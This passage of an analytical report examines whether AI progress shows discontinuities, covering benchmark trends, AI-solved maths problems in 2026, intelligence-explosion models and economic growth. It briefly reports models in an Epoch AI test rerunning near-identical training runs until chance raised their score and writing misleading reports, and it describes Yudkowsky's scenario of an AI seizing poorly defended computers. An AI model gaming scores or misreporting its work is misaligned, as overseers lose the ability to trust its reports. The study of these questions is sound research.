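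The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The break of 2024 was mainly in OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models show no break then, but one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If the whole field had doubled its pace twice, it would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024.

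The data don't clearly show whether scores jumped or began rising faster. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter finds that Anthropic's scores fit well with both: a jump when the company introduced Mythos, a larger type of model, and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz argues that a jump alone might fit the public models, but not the unreleased ones. Both therefore accept that Anthropic's pace has increased.

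### Tasks without an answer key

All the metrics that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so one would expect the fastest progress there. The agreement between METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it first appears.

Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the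 two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real work, so some gap is to be expected, and a constant ratio would be compatible with the same growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the break in growth rate could be much larger on benchmarks than in useful work.

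### Faster than forecast, or off the trend

Many people have experienced recent AI progress as a series of shocks. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

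A bad forecast is not evidence of a discontinuity, because the forecaster may have ignored the trend or expected it to slow down. Percentage scores also make a small error in timing look large. Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. These scores are 3.5 units of ability apart on the S-shaped curve, which is less than ten months of progress at the average pace on ARC-AGI-2.

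Progress in task length is easier to compare with expectations, because the forecaster Ajeya Cotra recorded both the trend and her own prediction. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24, with an 80% chance of a result below about 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low.

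GPT-6 Astra, released about ten months after Opus 4.5, reached roughly 40 hours. That is three doublings, and how surprising it was depends on the baseline:

| Doubling time used as the baseline | Expected time horizon after ten months | Lead of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 15 hours | 9 months |
| 131 days (since 2023, estimated in January 2026) | 25 hours | 3 months |
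| 110 days (estimated in November 2026) | 34 hours | 1 month |

The last row is partly circular, because METR made that estimate after the result was in. The error ranges are also wide enough to make even the nine-month lead uncertain. Cotra's forecast was clearly too low, but AI was at most modestly ahead of the trend already visible in January.

The ten-year threshold is of little use here, as with other fast-growing metrics. Even on the slowest of the three baselines, ten years of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 400,000. A jump that large from Opus 4.5 would have required the next model to complete tasks that take one person about a thousand years of full-time work.

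## The open problems of mathematics in 2026

People were solving open problems in mathematics long before AI could help, so the record of those solutions provides a much longer baseline than AI benchmarks for judging what AI did in 2026.

AI reached this level quickly. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In June 2026 the leading models still fell short of top mathematicians on a research-level test (Husain, *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*). On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released results on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which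 had been open since 1859.

### Counting solved problems

The simplest metric is how many problems on a fixed list have been proved or disproved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and followed the top 100. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in about six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four.

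The total for those 34 years can't have been more than 31, so the old pace was at most 31 ÷ 34, or 0.91 problems a year. This gives a minimum size for the change:

years of progress = 32 ÷ 0.91 − 0.5 ≈ 34.6

This is well above the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump. It would reach the 100-year threshold for a large one only if people had solved ten or fewer of the problems between 1992 and 2025.

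The size of the lead depends on the baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, resolving 32 of 100 problems would take about 56 years. Treating the record of four resolutions in a year as normal would reduce that to eight years, and the lead to only 7.5 years.

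*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) uses another metric, the total time that the problems had been open. The total is 26,000 years of waiting, "answered or claimed in nineteen months". This is not equivalent to 26,000 years of progress, because many problems are open at the same time. A list of 100 open problems accumulates 100 years of waiting every year.

### What the ranking could bias

A ranking by mentions favours famous problems, which AI companies have the most reason to try to solve, so the count may exaggerate how much mathematics as a whole has sped up. It may also understate the old pace. If papers mention a problem less once someone has solved it, problems solved in the 1990s had less time to collect mentions, and fewer of them would make the top 100.

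Related problems are another difficulty, because one proof can settle several entries on a list. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, as judged by language models, and groups closely related ones into families. It still gives a large subproblem its own rank if mathematicians care about it separately. Results can also depend on one another. One of OpenAI's October papers settles whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

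A fixed list does avoid one common bias. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce successes but not failures, so the public usually can't work out a success rate. They gave five AI models 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, and the others solved none. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems for the October release and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of those as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. AI still fails on most of the open problems it tries, but so do mathematicians, and the old pace of less than one a year already reflects their failures.

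### A jump or a faster pace?

Each solved problem adds one to the count, which took a little over a year at the old pace. No single result, not even resolving the Riemann hypothesis, is a jump on this metric. The rise in 2026 would look like one leap in yearly data, but much of it would look like a steeper line in weekly data.

The October release is the main exception. It included results on 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500 problems, which is about 29 years of progress at the half-life that AI Impacts found. If only 63% of those results were full solutions, the same share as in the whole release, it equals about 17 years of progress. But this step is partly due to OpenAI's decision to publish everything on the same day.

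The overall pattern looks more like a growth-rate break. Resolving 32 problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, at least 70 times the old pace. But a growth-rate break has to last, and six months is too short to show that this one will. The pace can't last long on this list, since at that rate the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

It makes more sense to track the share of the remaining problems that people and AI solve. Solving 32% in six months implies a half-life of about 11 months, compared with about a century before AI. At that rate, 46 problems would be left after another six months and 31 after a year. If progress is slower, AI may have stopped improving, or only the hardest problems may be left. New problems could replace the old ones, but the mathematician Terence Tao warns that good open problems may become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also fears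 that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first.

A steady rise in AI ability could have produced the sudden rise in solved problems, which would fit the absence of a clear jump in broader measures of AI. A model slightly too weak to solve any famous problem adds nothing to the count, however fast models are improving, just as planes could not affect the Atlantic record until they had the range to cross. Once a model is good enough, its developer can run it on thousands of problems at the same time. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

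Even the Riemann hypothesis had an intermediate step. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip and, according to the hypothesis, are all on its centre line. Until 2026 mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. One of the October papers ruled out an eighth of the strip on each side, a result that the mathematician Tim Santens had considered "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026)). About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude ruled out zeros everywhere except on the centre line. In the previous 167 years, nobody had excluded a strip of any constant width, so neither advance can be meaningfully measured in years of progress.

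### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The obvious way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can reach. It can't be below 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

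The metric here is the lowest exponent that anyone has proved possible for matrix multiplication. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd brought it down to about 2.3755 in 1990, and by 2024 it was about 2.3713. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and reached 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Several mathematicians have since proved this result in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other researchers.

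On 24 November OpenAI proved by contradiction that no faster method exists. A faster method could be used to compress a certain kind of network again and again, until it was smaller than another theorem allows.

The fall from 2.3713 to 2.25 is 0.1213. How many years of progress this represents depends on which part of the record is used as the baseline. The last column subtracts the two years between 2024 and 2026.

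| Baseline | Change in the exponent | Average fall per year | Size of the 2026 jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 2.8074 to 2.3755 | 0.0206 | 4 years |
| 1969–2024 | 2.8074 to 2.3713 | 0.0079 | 13 years |
| 1990–2024 | 2.3755 to 2.3713 | 0.00012 | About 1,000 years |

All three baselines are linear and come from the same record. They differ because almost all the earlier progress came before 1990, and the exponent fell by only 0.004 over the next 34 years. The jump is large, moderate or below the threshold depending on where the baseline starts and ends.

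The 1990–2024 baseline seems the best guide to how surprising the result was, since a forecaster in 2024 would have had little reason to expect a return to the pace of the 1970s and 1980s. But the 1,000-year figure is sensitive to small changes in the exponents, because it comes from dividing by a very small number. Rounding the exponents for 1990 and 2024 to 2.376 and 2.371 would reduce it to about 820 years. The 13-year figure is more stable, but it averages a fast period and a very slow one, so it doesn't reflect the pace of either.

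Unlike the count of solved problems, the exponent dropped in one step. The September result alone accounts for at least 93% of the fall. The exponent cannot show a growth-rate break after that result, because 9/4 is exact and no further improvement is possible. Its staying constant over the next fifty years will therefore not indicate whether AI has stagnated.

The jump also has little practical value. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations to about a fifth, if the new method had no extra overhead. Maier expects no change in practical computing, because the result concerns how the work grows for extremely large matrices.

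### Is mathematics a special case?

AI may have advanced unusually fast in mathematics because computers can check proofs, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Checking can also be fast. According to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took less than 48 hours to check.

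Mathematics also needs no laboratory, patients or factory. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Experiments also require other skills. Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to scientists in other fields, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that biologists' intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft" to him. The open problems were already precise questions, whereas much of the work in other fields is deciding what to ask.

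Machine checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so most were ordinary written arguments. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider a normal rate of correction for research mathematics. Nor did the models succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which are often easy to verify but made up only 21% of the October results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

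The successes also spread quickly across mathematics. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described Erdős's problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found that two of the release's solutions, to very different problems, used a technique from his work. Applying a technique to problems far from those it was developed for is useful in every science.

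*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and nothing similar followed in medicine or law for decades. If mathematics is like chess, AI's success in it is a poor guide to progress in other fields. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models behind most of the 2026 results also write software and answer questions on almost any subject.

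Mathematics is therefore probably an early indicator for work that computers can check, such as much of programming and algorithm design. It is much weaker evidence about work that depends on experiments or judgment.

Even in mathematics, effects outside the field may take much longer to appear than the proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He still expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, unless people leave the work of understanding to AI as well.

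## Whether AGI would arrive as a jump in capability

AI has made no clear jump since 2012, and large jumps are rare in other technologies. Anyone who expects AGI to arrive as a jump therefore needs a reason to think it is different. As before, a jump means at least ten years of progress in one step, here measured in general capability against its earlier trend.

Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, asked readers to add to a list of reasons to expect a jump in capability. She didn't find any of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the question disagreed. The resulting review by AI Impacts also found none of the arguments convincing and called the question open. Paul Christiano reached a similar view at the same time in *Takeoff speeds*. The best-known argument for a jump is Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

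### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have much the same anatomy, though the human brain is about four times as large. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) takes this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". If so, a small improvement could turn a mediocre AI system into AGI. He calls the evidence light, because the two lineages diverged long enough ago for many separate changes to add up.

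The usual reply is that evolution selected for survival and success in social groups, not for technology, and AI Impacts doubts that early humans were far ahead by that standard. Someone who had bred apes for scientific ability would probably have produced many generations of poor scientists before a good one. Christiano adds that traits nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, which fits AI Impacts' survey, where product features jumped frequently. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

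Culture may also explain much of the human leap. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could teach their children, each generation could build on the last, and knowledge grew far faster than brains did. AI developers already keep what a model has learned and build on one another's methods, so they can't gain the same advantage a second time.

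Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines a weak point in Christiano's reply. The reply holds only if developers keep finding the simple changes that would make AI much more useful. Evolution left such a change unused for millions of years, and developers might overlook one too. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast transition.

A narrower version of the argument is that brain size made the difference between humans and chimpanzees, so more hardware could produce a similar jump in AI. AI companies have already tried this. The computing capacity they added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 alone, more than the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size, and general capability rose without a jump.

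### One missing insight

Intelligence might depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet, and finding it could cause a jump in AI capability, as the discovery of fission did in explosive power. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. It would take the argument more seriously if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Alternatively, deep learning (training large neural networks) may already be the key idea, in which case the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments.

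Past jumps in AI give some evidence of how large such jumps can be. AlexNet was three or four years ahead of trend, and reasoning models brought a small jump followed by faster progress. Neither of these important changes in method put AI ten years ahead of trend, though a future discovery could produce a larger jump.

### Thresholds in value

Steady technical progress can have sudden effects when something useful requires a minimum level of ability. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. Similarly, an AI system slightly better than a worker may be the first worth using in the worker's place.

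AI Impacts answers with an example about guns. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second and would be a hundred times more useful at 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to about a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much faster but also much more expensive, so its value for money might hardly jump. The cost of nuclear weapons fits this account, though the evidence is thin. The Atlantic crossing is a counterexample, because passengers cared about the speed of the crossing and it still jumped once planes could fly that far.

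Human ability also makes a poor single threshold, because people differ in skill and AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks. By late 2026, AI was proving famous conjectures but was still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This unevenness is also the basis of another argument for a jump. A car can't replace a driver until it is good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. But people can often use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers already do with satellite navigation. This doesn't work for every skill, since a person steering by hand can't react at a computer's speed. The argument therefore supports jumps in particular skills more than in general capability.

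### Arguments that need another jump first

AGI might take years to develop but would take little effort to copy, so one system could quickly become millions. AI Impacts considers it confused to expect a jump in capability for this reason. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it can't create one. Software companies can easily copy every new audio player too, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, if the model before AGI is nearly as good and already runs on the same computers, millions of copies of AGI add only the difference in capability between the two.

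The same reply applies to a version of the argument based on computing power. Finding a design for AGI probably takes more computation than training it, and training takes more than running it. The developer would therefore have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies immediately. Having those copies matters only if the new design is far better than the software already running on that hardware.

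Yudkowsky's argument about unused hardware similarly requires an AI to start with a small share of the computing power it could obtain. In 2008 he imagined an AI on a thousand processors taking over poorly defended computers across the internet and suddenly having thousands of times more computing power. That jump in compute could cause a jump in capability even if capability rose smoothly with compute. The scenario was easier to imagine when AI research used little hardware. Today's leading models already run in enormous data centres, which leaves less room for a sudden thousandfold gain.

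AGI might instead "start high" on a new metric, as the first aeroplane did on aeroplane width. But if the new trait mattered, some older, broader metric would also jump, and anyone making this argument still has to explain why that jump would happen.

Christiano's general argument for continuity is that before there is an extremely capable AI, there will probably be a slightly less capable one with almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky accepts that a less capable AI will probably come first, but not that its effect will be almost as large. In his view, a system may have 95% of the necessary technology and almost none of the impact, as chimpanzees did compared with humans.

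### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by using each improvement in its own research.

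He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. At a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. His earlier post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* contrasts this with a *k* of 0.9994, at which the reaction would not have sustained itself. Adding one more layer of uranium could be enough to make the reaction self-sustaining.

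Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI either to stall or accelerate explosively, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. It says a quantitative model pointing to very fast growth could change its view.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out such a model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing, and let *E* be total research effort. Then:

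growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

Once AI does all the research, effort equals the amount of compute, *c*, times the efficiency of the software, so *E* = *cA*. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by *A* gives the speed at which efficiency rises:

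d*A*/d*t* = θ·*c*^λ·*A*^(λ−β+1)

Dividing this by *A* gives the growth rate, θ·*c*^λ·*A*^(λ−β). Compute is fixed, so growth can speed up only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first takes a time *T*, all of them together take:

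*T* ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15*T*

Infinitely many doublings would therefore take about 15 times as long as the first one. Real software would reach some physical limit before then. In the table, λ is fixed at 0.6, β varies, and times are given as multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh | Time for infinitely many |
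|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 9% longer | 15 | 2.3 | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 10 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 19% shorter | 4.7 | 0.13 | 5.3 |

Even when *r* is 0.83, software efficiency doubles ten times, an improvement of about a thousandfold, though this takes twice as long as when *r* is 1.2. Yudkowsky is right that progress in this model either peters out or explodes in the long run, but near the threshold the two paths can look quite similar over a thousandfold improvement.

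### Is r above 1?

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes. The estimate of *r* was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

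Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of problem-solving software. Its median estimates of *r* were all above 1, but none significantly so, and each relied on a single average rate of progress. The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning don't quite fit the model, because they measure how efficiently systems learn rather than how efficiently they run. Still, returns in software look high compared with those in the whole American economy, where estimates of *r* are about 0.25 to 0.32.

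Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion from recent AI progress. In his model, better AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and it does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it has already taken over. Both must improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion, because the tasks depend on one another. Software progress alone caused an explosion in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

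These models leave out a possible bottleneck, which is the large amount of compute researchers need to test their ideas in large experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far extra thinking can make up for scarce compute. In the paper's main model, thinking substitutes well for compute, so an intelligence explosion could continue on fixed hardware. An alternative model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI systems. Thinking then hardly substitutes for compute at all, and a company with ten times as many virtual researchers but no more chips would make little extra progress. The data were too limited to choose between the two models.

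Some past software progress also depended on growing hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a very large one. With compute fixed, researchers would lose the gains from moving to larger runs. Davidson thinks this weakens the loop only slightly, given how AI companies probably measure progress.

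Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training time is another possible limit. If each new model takes three months to train, researchers can't keep shortening the development cycle unless they also shorten the training.

### How much AI research can AI do?

AI is already speeding up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

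A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability also depends on training compute, which hasn't sped up, so software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, then with a fixed supply of compute for experiments:

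speed-up in software progress = √(speed-up in labour)

Labour must therefore be four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises her guess to about ten because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. However, the result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, labour would be about three times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

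A model that can help researchers may still be unable to replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own mistakes. Each AI model got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's method would have scored 35% without an adjustment for how much it slowed training. It also seems to copy existing techniques.

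Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote misleading reports. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still didn't match the human method, even though they had probably been exposed to it already. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across the field.

In other tests, agents also executed well but produced few new ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question and did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In August 2026, Prime Intellect asked agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did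 far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Progress on well-defined research work has been fast. In November METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, with little instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

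Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. The comparison with mathematics is fair for the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making a program faster, but weaker for choosing which questions to pursue. People still do some essential parts of the research, so the equation *E* = *cA* describes a possible future rather than the present.

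### A break in time but not in effort

An intelligence explosion could break sharply with the past in calendar time and still be smooth relative to research effort. Rearranging Epoch AI's growth equation gives:

yearly rise in *A*^β = β × θ × *E*^λ

The right-hand side depends on how much effort goes into research, not on whether people or machines supply it. Plotting *A*^β against the running total of *E*^λ over the years gives a straight line. When AI takes over the research, progress continues along the same line, but faster.

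Whether this produces a jump in calendar time depends heavily on how suddenly AI takes over research. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year and AI abruptly multiplies research effort by 100. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 23 days. If *r* is 1.2, eleven doublings take about six months. Software would then be more than ten years ahead of its old trend, which is a moderate jump if it is measured twice a year. But if AI at first supplies only as much effort as the people it replaces, the first doubling still takes a year, and software needs almost 12 years to get ten years ahead.

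The evidence so far suggests that AI will automate research gradually, since it speeds up researchers well before it can replace them. But even if the share of automated tasks rises steadily, the largest gains could come abruptly at the end. If AI instantly does the tasks that used to take 90% of researchers' time, the work goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 100% people no longer limit it. The time needed for experiments or training could still limit these gains.

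Whether progress looks continuous also depends on which inputs are measured. Such an explosion could be compatible with Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, which includes research effort among the inputs. But someone who plotted capability against hardware alone would see a vertical line, because software would be improving while the number of chips stayed the same. To see the smooth relationship, a company would have to track how much research its AI systems were doing, which is much harder than counting chips.

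## Whether AGI would speed up the economy as industry did

AI software could improve a thousandfold without making the economy grow any faster. In the economy, a discontinuity would be a break in the growth rate of output. The baseline for comparison is recent growth of about 2% a year in American income per person, and of 3.7% a year in world output between 2000 and 2019.

To match the industrial revolution, AGI would have to raise growth from 2% a year to either 30% or 3%, depending on how the acceleration is measured. Britain's growth rate rose fifteenfold, which gives the 30% figure. But that was a rise of only about one percentage point, which gives 3%, close to Clancy's 2.8%.

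### How fast would count

Most thresholds in the debate about AI are nearer the higher figure. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, which is about ten times today's pace, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). At that rate, world output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30.

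Paul Christiano classifies a takeoff (the shift to much faster growth) by how suddenly growth speeds up. He calls it slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside historical experience. Suppose growth starts at 3% and doubles each year, to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%. By the end of the 48% year, output has more than doubled in four years but has never doubled in one, so the takeoff is slow. If growth quadruples each year instead, to 12%, 48% and 192%, output doubles in a single year first, and the takeoff is fast. This classification does not cover smaller breaks in growth. If growth rose to 10% and stayed there, output would take seven years to double, so neither kind of takeoff would occur.

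In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If progress were measured once a decade, that would be a jump of 90 years ahead of the previous trend, just under the threshold for a large discontinuity. A century of 2% annual growth raises income about sevenfold, and achieving the same rise in a decade would take growth of about 22% a year, though income need not grow as fast as technology advances.

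### The case against using GDP

Real GDP (a country's output, adjusted for inflation) may be a poor measure of what AI does. Its growth is an average across products, weighted by how much people spend on each:

growth of real GDP = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose software is 5% of spending and AI doubles the amount of it each year, which adds 5 percentage points to growth. If software then becomes so cheap that its share falls to 1%, another doubling adds only one point. *GDP per capita in 2050* gives the example of transistors, whose price has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion since 1960. At 1960 prices, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars, but statisticians use recent prices, at which those transistors are worth very little. Real GDP therefore mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least.

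Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that a welcome invention can lower GDP growth. In his example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by only 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before, and music too. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Trammell accepts that richer countries are generally more prosperous and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over the long run. But he argues that GDP is a bad guide to which of several possible futures would be better. If robots could build more robots, he thinks prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse.

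In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI risk, made a different case against relying on GDP. He cares about when people lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, which could happen before AI has much effect on output. A government that waited for GDP to accelerate might act too late.

Given these objections, slow GDP growth is weak evidence that little has changed. We can still ask whether GDP itself will break with its trend, and comparing AGI with the industrial revolution requires a metric that goes back that far.

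### Why growth could explode

In the standard growth model, output depends on workers and on capital, such as machines and buildings. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, each machine has half as many people to run it. If capital earns 40% of income, a typical assumption, output rises by only about 32%, so investment alone can't keep growth going.

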